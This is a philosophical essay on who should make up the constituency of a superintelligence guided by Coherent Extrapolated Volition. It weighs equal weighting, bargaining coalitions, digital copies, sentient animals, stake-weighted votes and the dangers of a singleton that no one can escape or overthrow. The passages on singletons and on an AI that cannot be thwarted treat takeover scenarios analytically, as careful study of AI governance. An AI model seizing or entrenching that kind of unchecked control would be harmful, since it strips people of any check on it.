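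The commenter also doubts that equal weight would prevent conflict. The natural way to do that is to give each person enough influence that they gain nothing by fighting. Equal weight would instead take a great deal of influence from almost every researcher, investor and regulator whose cooperation the project needs. The commenter compares this to the position of a world dictator who wants to be fair. The dictator could divide everything equally among the living or leave property as it is, and people could justifiably object to either.

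The commenter accepts the optimistic view that a superintelligence would create so much wealth that nobody would need to fight over shares, but only for people who just want to live happy, normal lives. Many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and those wishes conflict however rich everyone is. Someone who wants distant planets left untouched and someone who wants to settle them can't both have their way with the same planet.

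*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* accepts that all of humanity is a focal point but proposes a smaller group, living Nobel Prize winners, perhaps without the peace prize. Scanning a few hundred brains would be easier than scanning seven billion, and the project would not have to force anyone to take part. The winners would probably also have fewer conflicting wishes. The proposal rejects Yudkowsky's al-Qaeda test. Its author would want al-Qaeda to include all of humanity if it were building the superintelligence, but thinks people can judge for themselves that Nobel Prize winners would be a better choice still.

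One reader objected that the prize winners differ from other people mostly in intelligence, which CEV would supply anyway. The group is also less neutral than the proposal suggests, since fewer than one in twenty winners of the science prizes are women. Readers then discussed whom humanity would name if everyone's survival depended on picking the same person. The Pope seemed the most likely focal point, but one reader who agreed with this also thought he would be a bad choice to guide an AI.

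Counting everyone alive equally is easier to agree on quickly than the alternatives, because nobody has to judge who is wise or decide how much a billionaire should count relative to a farmer, or the living relative to the unborn. This holds only if the people who would lose influence want a settlement more than they want to keep their advantage.

### A coalition of people with power

Some defenders of CEV drop the appeal to fairness and rely on bargaining alone. In their view, humans form a natural coalition because together they control what future AIs will care about. Each person would most like the AI to follow only their own values, but they need one another's cooperation, so they agree to share. On this account, inclusion doesn't depend on moral status. Animals do not need to be included because nobody has to negotiate with them, and people who love animals can use their own share to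 protect them.

These defenders also think a complicated list would be much harder to agree on. If vegans insisted on adding animals, others would insist on adding their ancestors or the people of the far future. If each group made its addition a condition of joining, no agreement would be possible, and the strongest would take everything. A simple rule is also easier to verify, since people inspecting the AI's instructions could tell at a glance whether everyone counts equally.

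A developer does not need everyone's cooperation. It needs engineers, investors, electricity suppliers and at least one government, but it can do without a subsistence farmer in Niger. If people belong on the list because others need them, heads of state and AI company employees should count for far more than the farmer, and infants should not count at all. Critics of the coalition argument predict a similar outcome, in which a few powerful people, some of them representing countries, negotiate an improvised division. They know of no bargain that has ever given everyone in the world equal weight. Even Yudkowsky's later version gives some people more say than others, since the project's contributors could reject the outcome as a safeguard in case most of humanity proved selfish.

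Defenders answer that many countries already give each adult one vote, so extending this to the world would be a fairly small step. But governments may have accepted broad voting rights partly because they needed people's work and ideas. If AI does most of the work, governments will have less reason to share power with the people it replaces.

The defenders also answer that any reasonable division would be so much better than a fight for control of the world that nobody should quibble over the details. This is a good reason for powerful people to accept equal shares, but it is an equally good reason for the poorer half of the world to accept 2 per cent. The argument supports agreement on almost any terms, so it isn't a reason for equal ones.

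Who holds power can also change. If AIs became powerful before anyone settled the list, the same reasoning would justify including them, and it might justify dropping any humans whose help nobody needed any longer. The coalition argument may predict fairly well who will get onto the list, but it gives the people left off no reason to think those on it have any right to decide for them.

### Births, deaths and the date of the list

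Even after people agree to include everyone alive, they could try to change who is alive. A government might prolong the lives of those who share its values, neglect the others, or pay its supporters to have children.

Manipulating the list of living people would usually bring only small gains. If a country of 100 million people doubled its births from 1.5 million to 3 million a year, it would add 15 million extra names in ten years, less than 0.2 per cent of the world's list. Defenders of the list note that people already have motives for war and murder without it. Still, small numbers could matter if humanity were closely divided, and a share in a permanent decision might be worth more than anything governments have fought over so far.

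Designers could respond by choosing an exact moment and including everyone alive then. Later births and deaths would not change the list while the AI finished its calculation. But if designers announced the moment in advance, governments could try to affect the list before then. A past date would prevent that, as it would for electoral registers. If they chose the start of 2020, though, around 400 million people on the list would have died by the end of 2026, and about 900 million people born in that time would be left out. Designers would have to reconstruct the wishes of the dead from surviving records while excluding living children. This would weaken the claim that the list is simply everyone alive.

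A fixed date also leaves a great deal to luck, because someone who dies a minute before it has no say, while a baby born in that minute has a full say.

Critics also worry that the living could adopt policies that are deeply unjust to people not yet born. The usual reply is that the living care about other generations, so the AI would take that concern into account. It might also find that most people, on reflection, would want their descendants to be free to change. This is a reasonable hope, and if reflection makes the living more generous, CEV would protect future people better than a vote would. But where the interests of the living and the unborn conflict, only the wishes of the living would count directly. Under one proposed remedy, the living would first settle who counts as human, and the wishes of everyone in that class would then be extrapolated.

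Yudkowsky compares present-day programmers with ancient Greeks, who might have instructed a superintelligence to promote glorious deaths in battle. CEV would give the Greeks a way to escape their mistaken values, but they might also have been wrong about whose wishes to include. If they had included only free male citizens, the wishes of women and slaves would have mattered only as far as those citizens came to care about them. Present-day programmers may be making a similar mistake without noticing.

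### Voters who can copy themselves

Digital minds are the hardest case for a list that can admit new members. Bostrom and Shulman allow that some may have moral or political claims, so excluding them permanently could be a serious injustice. But if a digital mind and its copies doubled in number every day, they would outnumber humanity after 33 days. If someone made a trillion copies of themselves just before the AI drew up its list, the copies would make up more than 99 per cent of it.

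Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers software that reproduces the workings of a human brain closely enough to do almost any human job. People could copy it cheaply, and the copies would develop separately and interact. Shulman argues that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related copies that were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. If so, the members of a group would probably act together politically too, and a large enough group could be a permanent majority.

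Designers could count only biological humans. That would prevent this kind of takeover, but it would exclude an emulation that remembered a human childhood and still had the same friends. They could instead divide a person's weight among all their copies. This works well for identical copies, because nobody would gain influence by making them. It becomes less fair as the copies grow apart. Nobody thinks identical twins should each have half a vote, although they begin as a single embryo. After thirty years of separate lives, two copies might disagree about almost everything, yet each would still have half a share.

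Another suggestion is to weight the copies according to the extrapolated wishes of a small group of moral philosophers. Someone would then have to choose the philosophers, and people could dispute that choice for the same reasons they dispute the list.

A fixed date helps if it comes before anyone can make such copies. The list would then contain only humans, who could decide later which digital minds to admit and on what terms. But the digital minds would depend entirely on the goodwill of people who might profit from owning them.

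### Counting every sentient being

Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* argues against including only humans. It proposes Sentientist CEV, which would extrapolate the wishes of all sentient beings, meaning those that can have good or bad experiences. The proposal would include any being with a non-negligible chance of sentience, because the AI might harm it.

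Moret asks readers to imagine a CEV that extrapolates only men's wishes, or only those of the chief executive whose laboratory builds the AI. Few people would accept leaving women out on the grounds that the men might come to care about them after enough reflection. Moret thinks animals have an even stronger case for direct inclusion. Humans tend to care less about beings unlike themselves, and they already cause immense suffering on factory farms for a small gain in pleasure. A superintelligence could cause far more suffering, for example by spreading wildlife to other planets or running vast simulations containing suffering minds.

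Yudkowsky replies that humans can choose to protect animals, and Moret's analogy does not fully answer this. CEV would use the wishes people would have after much more thought, and they might then be horrified by factory farming. Arbital adds that few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could provide for everyone, so a small minority with strong feelings should be able to prevent it. Even so, the animals' protection would depend on reflection changing people's minds, and Moret reasonably asks why anyone should take that chance with so many lives.

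Protection by a passionate minority also depends on how the AI combines people's wishes. In a bargaining model that Nick Bostrom proposed, a lottery picks one participant to decide everything if the participants can't agree. Suppose 1 per cent of people want to create a hell for everyone else that would be 100 times as bad as the best future would be good. Without an agreement, the others face a 99 per cent chance of +1 and a 1 per cent chance of −100, for an average of −0.01. They would be better off getting nothing, so the cruel minority could demand the whole future in exchange for doing no harm.

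Thomas Cederborg pointed out this problem, and Yudkowsky agreed in a 2023 addition to the Arbital page that it rules out bargaining from such a lottery. He added that CEV was probably never a good thing for humans at their present level of intelligence to try to implement, even with a long time to deliberate. His defence of the living as a constituency therefore belongs to a plan he no longer thinks people should carry out themselves.

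Widening the list to every sentient being raises other problems. About 27 billion chickens are alive, so if each being counted equally, chickens alone would outweigh humans by more than three to one. Another worry is that predators might want violent things. Moret replies that their victims would be on the list too, and that few wishes are stronger than the wish to escape terrible suffering.

Moret also proposes that the AI follow the wishes of whoever exists at each moment, adding new beings as they come into existence. If it instead tried to satisfy whoever might exist after it acted, it could create huge numbers of digital minds with simple wishes and satisfy those. Moret expects existing beings to foresee this danger and avoid it. But a narrow majority could also foresee that creating many minds who shared its outlook would keep it in power permanently.

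Moret does not conclude that people should always insist on the wider list. If some of those with power over the AI strongly preferred a human-only list, pressing for Sentientist CEV might provoke a backlash that left animals and digital minds worse off. An advocate for animals could accept the human-only list for that reason and still think animals have a right to be included.

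## Does the tolerance survive when everything is at stake?

An animal advocate who accepts a human-only list risks much more than a seventeen-year-old who accepts the voting age. The seventeen-year-old can vote in the next election, but a bad instruction to the superintelligence could make animals suffer for as long as they exist. Both boundaries are arbitrary, so if only the voting age is tolerable, the reason must be that less is at stake.

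### What makes stakes total

A decision has total stakes when it could determine everything important in everyone's future, perhaps irreversibly. Such a decision combines a large possible loss, a wide range of issues and irreversibility, which often occur separately. For example, a government that floods a valley for a reservoir may take nearly everything from the people who live there, but it decides nothing else about their country. A country that adopts a new constitution for a ten-year trial changes almost every part of public life, but it can go back afterwards. If a rare beetle dies out, nobody can bring it back, but most people never notice.

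A superintelligence that carried out a founding instruction could combine all three. Irreversibility is especially bad for people wrongly left off the list, because it removes the usual remedy of being let in later. That remedy can already be slow: Swiss women waited 123 years for the federal vote, from the constitution of 1848 until 1971. Suppose exclusion harms people by the same amount every year. If each year there is a 5 per cent chance that the people on the list let them in, they will wait 20 years on average. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, they will wait 1,000 years. An AI that enforced a permanent instruction could reduce the chance to zero from the first day, and then even a small yearly harm would add up without limit.

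### The argument against tolerance

The argument against relying on a conventional constituency runs as follows:

1. People reasonably accept an arbitrary boundary only because a wrong exclusion costs a limited amount and someone can correct it later.
2. When everything is at stake, the cost may have no limit and nobody may be able to correct it.
3. So when everything is at stake, people's agreement on a boundary is not enough to justify it.

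History gives the first premise some support. For generations, Americans lived with a voting age of twenty-one in most states. It became much harder to defend during the Vietnam War, when men could be drafted at eighteen and killed before they were old enough to vote. In 1971 the states took only about three months to ratify an amendment that lowered the voting age to eighteen.

But people do accept some arbitrary lines when the loss is total and permanent. A hospital with one liver and two equally sick patients may give it to the one who joined the waiting list a day earlier. The other patient may die, yet the rule seems fair because there is only one liver and the hospital has to choose somehow. Places on a list of voters are not scarce, so designers who leave out a billion people cannot defend the choice on those grounds. The first premise is therefore too strong, but a weaker version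 is plausible, which is that the greater the possible loss, the less acceptable it is to draw an unnecessary line.

The second premise also needs qualifying, because a single vote is worth little even when everything is at stake. Suppose 8.2 billion people vote, each equally likely to choose either side. The chance that everyone else ties, so that one more vote decides the result, is about 1 in 113,000. If losing would shorten someone's life by fifty years, a vote is worth at most about four hours of life to them. Real votes are seldom so evenly balanced, so a vote is usually worth far less.

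A baby born a minute after the list closes loses very little influence. Leaving out all 2.5 billion children is much worse, because together they could change the result. High stakes are therefore a much stronger objection to a boundary that excludes a whole group with its own interests than to a cut-off that misses a few people who resemble those on the list.

#### Rousseau's two rules

Rousseau's chapter *Voting*, in *The Social Contract* (1762), supports the idea that a convention good enough for ordinary decisions may not be good enough for grave ones. He says the graver a question is, the nearer the winning opinion should come to unanimity. His rule concerns how many votes a proposal needs and takes the list of citizens as given, but a higher threshold reduces the harm that a mistaken list can do.

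In the earlier worldwide example, adding the children to the 5.7 billion adults changed the winner. If an instruction instead needed the support of 72 per cent of adults, any that passed would have more than 4.1 billion supporters. That is over half of everyone alive, so the instruction would have a majority even if every child opposed it, and nobody would have to guess what infants want. The same method does not work for future people, who could easily outnumber the living. If there were twice as many of them, a unanimous vote of the living would represent only a third of the total.

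Requiring near-unanimity also favors anyone who prefers what happens when no instruction passes. If the AI does nothing by default, a minority that likes the world as it is can block every change. If a company decides by default, its supporters have a reason to vote against everything. Designers who raise the threshold therefore have to justify what the AI does when no instruction reaches it.

Rousseau requires actual unanimity only for the social compact, the agreement that founds a state. He says that people who refuse to join do not invalidate the compact but remain "foreigners among citizens". Choosing a superintelligence's constituency is more like founding a state than passing a law. But an AI that acted on the whole world would affect those who refused to join as much as those who agreed.

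But his second rule is that the more urgent a matter is, the smaller the majority it should need, and that a majority of one is enough when people must decide at once. An instruction to a superintelligence could be both grave and urgent, so anyone who cites the first rule against a conventional list also has to address the second.

### Votes in proportion to stakes

High stakes might also be a reason to give some people's votes more weight. The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. By stakes they mean how much the options differ in their effect on someone's interests, so feeling strongly about an issue does not earn anyone extra votes. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, state a similar rule as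 a fraction:

weight of a person's vote = that person's stake ÷ the sum of everyone's stakes

Suppose a village votes on a dam, and each vote is weighted by the voter's stake. A hundred people would get slightly cheaper electricity and have a stake of 1 each, while ten would lose their homes and have a stake of 30 each. The stakes add up to 400, so each of the hundred has 0.25 per cent of the vote and each of the ten has 7.5 per cent. The dam would win 100 to 10 with equal votes, but it loses 300 to 100 with weighted votes.

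The weighted result also does more good overall, since the dam would bring gains of 100 and losses of 300. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove more generally that if people vote in their own interests and the weights match their stakes, the option with the greater total benefit always wins. The total can also count benefits to the worst-off for more. The vote is still necessary because the weights measure only how much people stand to gain or lose, not which option they prefer.

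Now suppose all 110 people have a stake of 100. Each person's share of the total is 1 in 110, so the rule gives everyone an equal vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think this explains why equal votes seem right in national elections, where citizens have roughly similar stakes. The same reasoning suggests a defence of equal votes for a superintelligence's constituency, since everybody would have everything at stake.

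That defence has a gap, because large stakes need not be equal. If everyone in the village had a thousand times as much to lose, the weights would be the same as before. But if an instruction delayed medical research by ten years, a dying patient might lose everything and a healthy teenager very little. An instruction about life in the next century would probably matter more to the teenager.

Deciding a wide range of issues helps to fill this gap. In a later essay, *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Robert Goodin defends equal votes in electing representatives who decide many different matters. Some people have more at stake in schools and others in roads, but over enough issues the differences may roughly balance out. That is less likely with a water board, which decides only one kind of thing. A superintelligence that could act on everything would have the widest range of issues, which supports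 equal votes even though it makes a bad instruction more dangerous. Limiting the AI to a few tasks would reduce the danger but also weaken this argument for equality.

Equal votes have a practical advantage too, because nobody has to measure stakes. Goodin notes that people who report their own stakes have a reason to exaggerate them. Experts would disagree about what to measure. Brighouse and Fleurbaey want to measure stakes by a theory of social justice, and Angell and Huseby object that this would impose one view of justice before anyone had voted on it. An AI might estimate everyone's stakes better than people could, but then it would be deciding how much weight to give each of the people it was supposed to obey.

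### When everyone has a stake every time

If an instruction could change every life, the all-affected principle gives everyone alive a claim to a say in it. Goodin reached a similar conclusion about ordinary politics in his 2007 article *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*. Who is affected by a decision depends partly on what the voters decide, so its actual effects cannot determine who should vote. He would therefore include everyone any possible decision might affect, which means "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". He accepts that this is impossible in practice and suggests instead using international law to compensate people for harm done to them from abroad.

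Arrhenius thinks the principle does not have to go so far. Suppose one policy would benefit group X by 10 and harm group Y by 10, while another would benefit X by 5 and leave Y as it is. The members of Y have 10 at stake whichever policy is chosen, so we can tell before the decision that they should have a say. People with nothing at stake do not need a say. Icelanders, for example, have no claim to help choose a school curriculum in Waco, Texas.

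For ordinary politics, Arrhenius seems to have the better argument, because it is odd to give people a say over a choice that makes no difference to them. But when everything is at stake, as with a superintelligence, the actual choice affects every living person, so his narrower rule produces the same list of living people as Goodin's. That list is stable enough to answer Song's objection.

The all-affected principle gives designers a much better reason to include all living people than the fact that "everyone alive" is an obvious place to stop. If convention were the only reason, a subsistence farmer left off the list could complain only that the designers had broken it. Under the principle, the farmer has a claim because the instruction will shape his or her life, even if nobody expected the designers to include farmers.

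The argument covers only instructions that affect everyone. If the AI asked whether to move one village away from a volcano, Arrhenius's rule would leave the decision mostly to the villagers. People on the list can also still lose the vote. Cabrera argues that permanent minorities need rights as well as votes, because they can lose every vote however widely a state extends the franchise. People who lose a single irreversible vote need those rights even more, because they get none of Ana's later chances.

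### Those the living may not speak for

The all-affected principle also covers future people, animals and perhaps digital minds, since an instruction could affect their interests too, and most of them could not vote. If these groups make up most of those the instruction affects, it would be misleading for designers to include all living people on principle but treat everyone else as a marginal case to be settled by convention.

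Brighouse and Fleurbaey would have trustees represent the interests of those who cannot vote, still in proportion to their stakes. For future generations, they prefer to make the whole electorate the trustee, because assuming that voters do not care about the future would be insulting and might become self-fulfilling. This seems reasonable in an ordinary state, but when everything is at stake, the choice of trustee can matter more than the principle of proportionality.

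Suppose future people have 90 per cent of the total stakes and the living have the rest. If separate trustees hold future people's votes, they can outvote the living on everything. If living voters share those votes equally, each voter's weight grows tenfold but their relative weights stay the same. Future people then gain only if the extra responsibility makes voters more considerate. Designers could compromise by giving separate trustees, say, a third of the votes, but the proportional rule gives no reason to prefer that fraction, so the choice would again be arbitrary and could decide the result.

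*Defining the demos* gives a reason to leave some of these beings out. It argues that democratic procedures express people's agency, so only agents can have the vote, and that some beings with interests are not agents. It favors limiting what a group may do to outsiders over giving a vote to everyone whose interests are at stake. This would explain why a cow has no vote without implying that voters may do whatever they like to cows. But a list based on agency could leave out newborn babies, who are not yet agents in the relevant sense, and include a digital mind that could argue and plan.

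A convention about these groups is easier to accept when their interests mostly match those of the people on the list, and much harder when voters would gain by harming those left out. For example, if the AI asks whether to prevent human extinction, living voters who want to survive will also protect the people who come after them. But people have often been too quick to assume that interests match, as James Mill did in 1820 when he argued that women did not need the vote because their fathers' or husbands' interests included theirs. Anyone who relies on shared interests should therefore have to show that they exist.

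### A majority that would permit slavery

Yudkowsky describes an extreme conflict on Arbital. He supposes that 90 per cent of humanity, even after ideal reflection, would want a world in which they had rights themselves but could create artificial people, own them and hurt them. The other 10 per cent, who include the people building the AI, find this horrifying. Every living human is already included, so applying the all-affected principle to the living would add no one, and the artificial people would still be enslaved.

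Yudkowsky argues that the usual reasons for deferring to everyone would no longer apply. The builders cannot appeal to fairness, because deferring would be unfair to the artificial people. They owe the majority nothing for its support, because in this example it never supported the project. By the builders' own standards, reflection has not led the majority to a wiser answer. The builders also cannot rely on a passionate minority to bargain for protection, because the majority wants its power over the artificial people too much to give it up.

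Weighting votes by stakes would not reliably prevent this. Suppose ninety humans favor slavery and ten oppose it, each with a stake of 1. If each artificial person has a stake of 30 and a trustee votes on that person's behalf, three of them are enough to defeat the proposal, by 100 to 90. But Yudkowsky assumes that the owners would get enormous satisfaction from their power. If each owner had a stake of 100, slavery would win unless there were at least 300 victims to vote against it. It would be absurd if slavery were wrong with 300 slaves but not with 299.

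Angell and Huseby avoid this by assuming that any reasonable version of the all-affected principle ignores interests in harming others. The owners' pleasure in ruling would then give them no extra votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would probably also reject slavery, since they say that letting others decide whether someone should be beaten plainly violates their principle. I think both pairs are right about slavery, but in each case the artificial people's protection comes from a judgement about which interests count or what nobody may do to another person.

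Their absence also creates a problem that better representation cannot fully solve. If the voters are deciding whether artificial people will be free or enslaved, the artificial people clearly have a stake in the decision. But the voters might be deciding whether to create slaves or nobody. If they choose nobody, the beings they spared from slavery will never exist, and philosophers disagree about whether a being who never exists can have a stake in anything. Most people would still object to creating slaves, and they don't need to settle that question first.

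Yudkowsky's own remedy is a check by the project's contributors. The AI would first work out what everyone on Earth would want, then whether the contributors, weighted by how much they had contributed, would accept the result. They could only approve or reject it, not rewrite it in their favour. If they rejected it, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people's reasoning that would disregard everyone else if given unchecked power. The contributors would vote once more, and if they still objected, the AI would shut down safely.

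Yudkowsky defends the second attempt by arguing that people who think it acceptable to ignore others when they have power cannot consistently complain if the builders ignore that part of them. This answers the would-be slave owners quite well. But the check works only if the contributors are better than the majority, as the example assumes. If the investors and engineers also wanted to own artificial people, they would approve the first result. The remedy therefore replaces the question of who belongs to humanity with the question of who can be trusted to overrule it, and contributing money or code is weak evidence that someone can be trusted to do so.

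### The cost of having no list

High stakes also make it more dangerous to have no agreed list. Arbital argues against accommodating every moral view about who counts, partly because the builders want to avoid "slap-fights over world domination". While people argued about whether to include chimpanzees, one company might take control of the AI, or a danger that the AI could have prevented might kill everyone. On this view, a conventional boundary is more valuable when everything is at stake. Rousseau's rule about urgent decisions supports the same conclusion.

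An invented calculation shows how much this reply can justify. Suppose a conventional list is worth 80, a better list 100, and no list 0. If another year of discussion is certain to produce the better list, waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk of disaster during that year is below 20 per cent. If the year has only an even chance of producing the better list, and people would otherwise use the conventional one, the limit falls to about 11 per cent.

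Making all three values a thousand times larger does not change either limit. So high stakes alone cannot show that people should settle quickly, just as they could not show that everyone's vote should count equally. Whether people should settle quickly depends on how much worse the conventional list is than a better one, compared with how bad it would be to have no list.

The answer also depends on whose losses the figures include. The conventional version might be worth 80 to an adult on the list, but it might be worth −100, which is worse than having no list, to a digital mind it would leave open to enslavement. The danger of deadlock is a good reason for the adult to accept the list, but not for the digital mind to do so.

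The reply therefore works best for disputes in which each side could accept the other's list. People who disagree about whether to include everyone alive on 1 January or on 1 March should pick a date and move on, particularly if a real danger is approaching. The reply works badly when the settlement would harm the disputed group. Even then, an emergency might justify using an imperfect list to deal with the immediate danger, such as an engineered disease that is already spreading. It would hardly justify using the same list to decide whether anyone may ever own an artificial person.

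Designers should also ask where the urgency comes from. If an outside danger sets the deadline, everyone has a reason to compromise. But a developer might announce that it will switch on its AI in March and that people can accept its list or have no say. The developer could remove that deadline by waiting, so the deadline does not justify its list.

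## Does the tolerance survive when there is no other jurisdiction?

Canadians who live in Canada cannot vote in Norwegian elections, and few of them mind. This is partly because they can vote at home, their own government can complain if Norway mistreats them, and they can go back if they move to Norway and dislike it. Someone left out of the group a superintelligence defers to might have no other jurisdiction in which to vote, seek protection or live.

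In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can defeat any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Smaller authorities may survive beneath it. Under a superintelligent machine, France might still run its own schools and courts, and people might hardly notice the AI from day to day. If two rival groups each had a superintelligence and neither could overrule the other, the world would not have a singleton.

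Bostrom sees large advantages in a singleton. For example, it could end arms races between rival states. But he also lists what limits the damage when one state among many goes wrong. Its people can emigrate, other states can intervene or overtake it, and their example can inspire reform. None of these would help under a bad singleton.

### A way out

In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1978) wrote that people can respond to a failing organisation by staying and complaining, which he called voice, or by leaving, which he called exit. Among the Nambikuara of Brazil, families would join another band if they thought their chief demanded too much or found too little food. In 1778 the French statesman Turgot hoped that European governments would have to be just because their subjects could escape to America.

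Exit can put pressure on a government even when most people stay. In the late 1950s Ireland was losing about 1.5 per cent of its population to emigration each year. Emigration became an election issue, and in 1958 the country adopted an economic plan meant to persuade people to stay. East Germany was also losing people, and in 1961 it built the Berlin Wall to stop them from leaving.

Exit is already weak, however, so a world without it might seem to lose little. The latest UN estimate, reported in the International Organization for Migration's *World Migration Report 2026* (2026), is that there were 304 million international migrants in mid-2024, or about 3.7 per cent of the world's population. Opportunities to migrate have grown mainly for people in richer countries. Many of those who most need to leave can't. More than 120 million people were displaced at the end of 2024, and most displaced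 people remain inside their own countries.

The rich can also use exit against everyone else. Montesquieu welcomed bills of exchange in the eighteenth century because merchants could use them to move wealth out of a king's reach. Hirschman points out that wealthy people now also send money abroad to resist taxes and social reforms.

The 3.7 per cent figure, though, counts only people who have moved, not everyone who could. Ireland's example also suggests that a government may change course when quite a small share of its people leave. So exit helps make borders tolerable, but much more for an engineer with savings than for a subsistence farmer. The farmer, who had little chance of leaving anyway, would lose less in a world with no exit.

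Hirschman also thought that people put more effort into voice when they cannot leave. He expected the owners of capital in the most powerful countries, who feel they have nowhere else to go, to campaign harder and make more concessions. People who could never escape a superintelligence's decisions would likewise have good reason to take part in making them. But that helps only those who have a voice, and excluded groups might even find it harder to get one. Hirschman suggested that European governments before the First World War felt safer extending the vote because so many discontented people had already left for America. The members of a singleton's constituency might be slower to admit people they feared, because those people could not leave.

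### A protector for everyone

Most people think a government should do more for its own citizens than for foreigners. Robert Goodin argued in 1988 that this special duty is a share of a general one. Everybody has some duty to help a drowning swimmer, but hundreds of bathers rushing in would get in each other's way, so the job goes to a lifeguard. Hospitals likewise assign each patient to a particular doctor, because patients would do badly if every doctor split the day among all of them. On Goodin's account, borders assign people to states in much the same way. *Democratic Theory, the Boundary Problem, and Global Reform* (2017) quotes his conclusion that special duties derive "the whole of their moral force" from general ones.

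An arbitrary border can be harmless for the same reason that it matters little which of two competent doctors has a patient on their list, provided that both have enough time and medicine. Goodin contrasts this view of borders with the idea that a state is a club for mutual benefit. Such a club would have to admit foreign workers who contribute more than they receive, and expel citizens with severe disabilities who will never do so. States often do neither, and most people are glad that they don't expel disabled citizens.

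But the arrangement works only if everyone has a protector. If a clerical error leaves a patient on nobody's list, all the hospital's doctors are responsible for that patient. Goodin argues that all states are likewise responsible for refugees whose own state has failed them. He thinks it wrong for states to press their citizens' claims hard at the expense of people who have no advocate. He also suggests that states are allowed to deny foreigners political rights presumably because foreigners can take part in politics at home.

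A superintelligence's designers could not excuse an arbitrary boundary by saying that another jurisdiction covers the people it leaves out. A hospital with two doctors can divide its patients between them arbitrarily without hurting anyone, because every patient still has a doctor. If the hospital had only one doctor, letting that doctor ignore some patients would hurt them, because the hospital would be turning them away.

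Goodin's account does give people left off the list a strong claim to protection. A refugee has a claim on states as a group, so each state can wait for another to act. If only one agent can protect anybody, it can't leave the duty to someone else, just as a person alone on a beach can't when a swimmer is in trouble. Designers who relied on Goodin would therefore have to make the AI protect everyone, including people whose views it did not count.

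People who can form their own views usually want some part in governing themselves. Protection might be enough in some cases, since patients do not elect their doctors and a newborn baby needs care more than a vote. Goodin recognises the wish for self-government when he considers whether his theory implies that a poor country should volunteer as a richer country's colony. He answers that it does only if the people have no strong interest in national autonomy and the coloniser really serves them. Protected outsiders would also find it harder to get help if they were mistreated. A Canadian whom Norway mistreats can ask Canada for help, but someone whom the AI mistreated could complain only to the AI or to the people who instruct it.

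#### People whom no state would claim

In *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, Hannah Arendt wrote that earlier refugees could usually find a new home, but people who lost their place in the system of states in the first half of the twentieth century could not. Every country was closed to them, and no territory remained where they could found a community of their own.

Arendt proposed judging whether someone had lost the protection of the law by asking if they would be better off committing a crime. The police could intern or deport a stateless person who had done nothing, but the same person accused of a small theft would get a lawyer and a trial. During the Second World War even enemy aliens were better off than the stateless, because their governments still protected them indirectly through international agreements. Stateless people in some internment camps were free to say what they liked,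 but nobody had to take any notice of it.

Arendt concluded that people need a "right to have rights", meaning a place in some community where others judge them by what they do and think. She wrote that losing this place could amount to expulsion from humanity only in "a completely organized humanity". A superintelligence with a single constituency would organise humanity more completely than states ever did. A refugee in the 1930s could ask dozens of governments for help, and Mexico took in some of those who fled Spain. People excluded from a superintelligence's sole constituency could ask only that constituency to admit them.

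Rival states also created this problem, however, and a list of all living humans would leave no living human stateless. Arendt still doubted that world government would be a solution. She thought a highly organised humanity might one day decide by majority vote that it would be better off liquidating some of its members. The victims would have had votes too, so being on the list would make people members of the community without guaranteeing that the other members would let them live. They would also need the kind of rights that Cabrera wants for permanent minorities.

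### Other countries as a comparison

Citizens who are told that a different electorate would be disastrous can often check by looking at another country. Swiss campaigners for women's suffrage could point to Germany and Austria, where women had voted since 1919. When Austria lowered the voting age for national elections to sixteen in 2007, other countries could see the results before deciding whether to do the same.

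Having other jurisdictions helps because people can learn from them. Suppose there are 200 states with equal populations, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of adopting a disastrous rule about who counts. On average, 20 states will adopt it and 10 per cent of people will live under it. A singleton with the same chance of error would also expose an average of 10 per cent of people, because it would expose everybody one time in ten. But if half of the 20 states notice that the other 180 are doing better and change their rule, the average falls to 5 per cent. A singleton can't correct itself this way because there are no other states to compare it with.

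Real states don't make their mistakes independently. In 1890 no self-governing country let women vote in national elections, so comparing countries would not have revealed much. But New Zealand could still go first in 1893 without persuading the rest of the world.

A superintelligence might make up for some of this by predicting, perhaps in great detail, what other constituencies would choose. Those predictions could be much more informative than looking at other countries, but people would have to trust predictions from the system whose arrangements they were trying to judge. Arendt's account of stateless people also shows that comparing countries can fail, because a wrong that every country commits may look normal.

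### Help from outside

In 1979 Tanzania's army drove Idi Amin from power in Uganda, and Vietnam's drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia. Both governments had their own reasons, but they ended two of the worst regimes of the time. Other states have often done much less, as when they failed to stop the genocide in Rwanda in 1994. Arendt reports that before the Second World War some Western police forces worked closely with the Gestapo, and that the Dutch would intern people who had escaped from Nazi concentration camps.

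Outside intervention is therefore an unreliable check, and it can make things worse. It could not check a singleton at all, because a singleton can by definition defeat any challenger. Bostrom adds that surveillance and control over people's minds might make a singleton permanently stable. The check would have to come from inside, either from the people who give the AI its instructions or from limits built into it. Someone excluded from the constituency would have no say in the instructions and would depend entirely on the built-in limits.

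### Old objections to a world state

Philosophers worried about a single world authority long before anyone imagined an AI in that role, and Song collects several of their objections. Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that laws lose their force as a government extends its reach, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. John Rawls agreed that a world government would be either a despotism or a fragile empire in which regions kept fighting for their freedom.

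The prediction of collapse assumes that governments find distant places hard to control. A superintelligence able to act everywhere would not, so the objection hardly applies to it. But that makes the prediction of despotism more worrying. Kant's despotism would eventually fall apart, and Rawls's regions would have some chance of breaking away. Under a superintelligence, rebellion would be hopeless, so a region that wanted autonomy would have to persuade the constituency to grant it.

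Supporters of deference can fairly answer that if an AI obeyed billions of people, no despot could use it to get rich or imprison critics. But a majority could still treat a region much as a despot would. Song also warns that a world state would be more vulnerable to corruption, and that a dominant country could use one to extend its power and describe its violence as police work. Even if the AI itself could not be bribed, the people who maintain it, draw up the list or word the questions might be.

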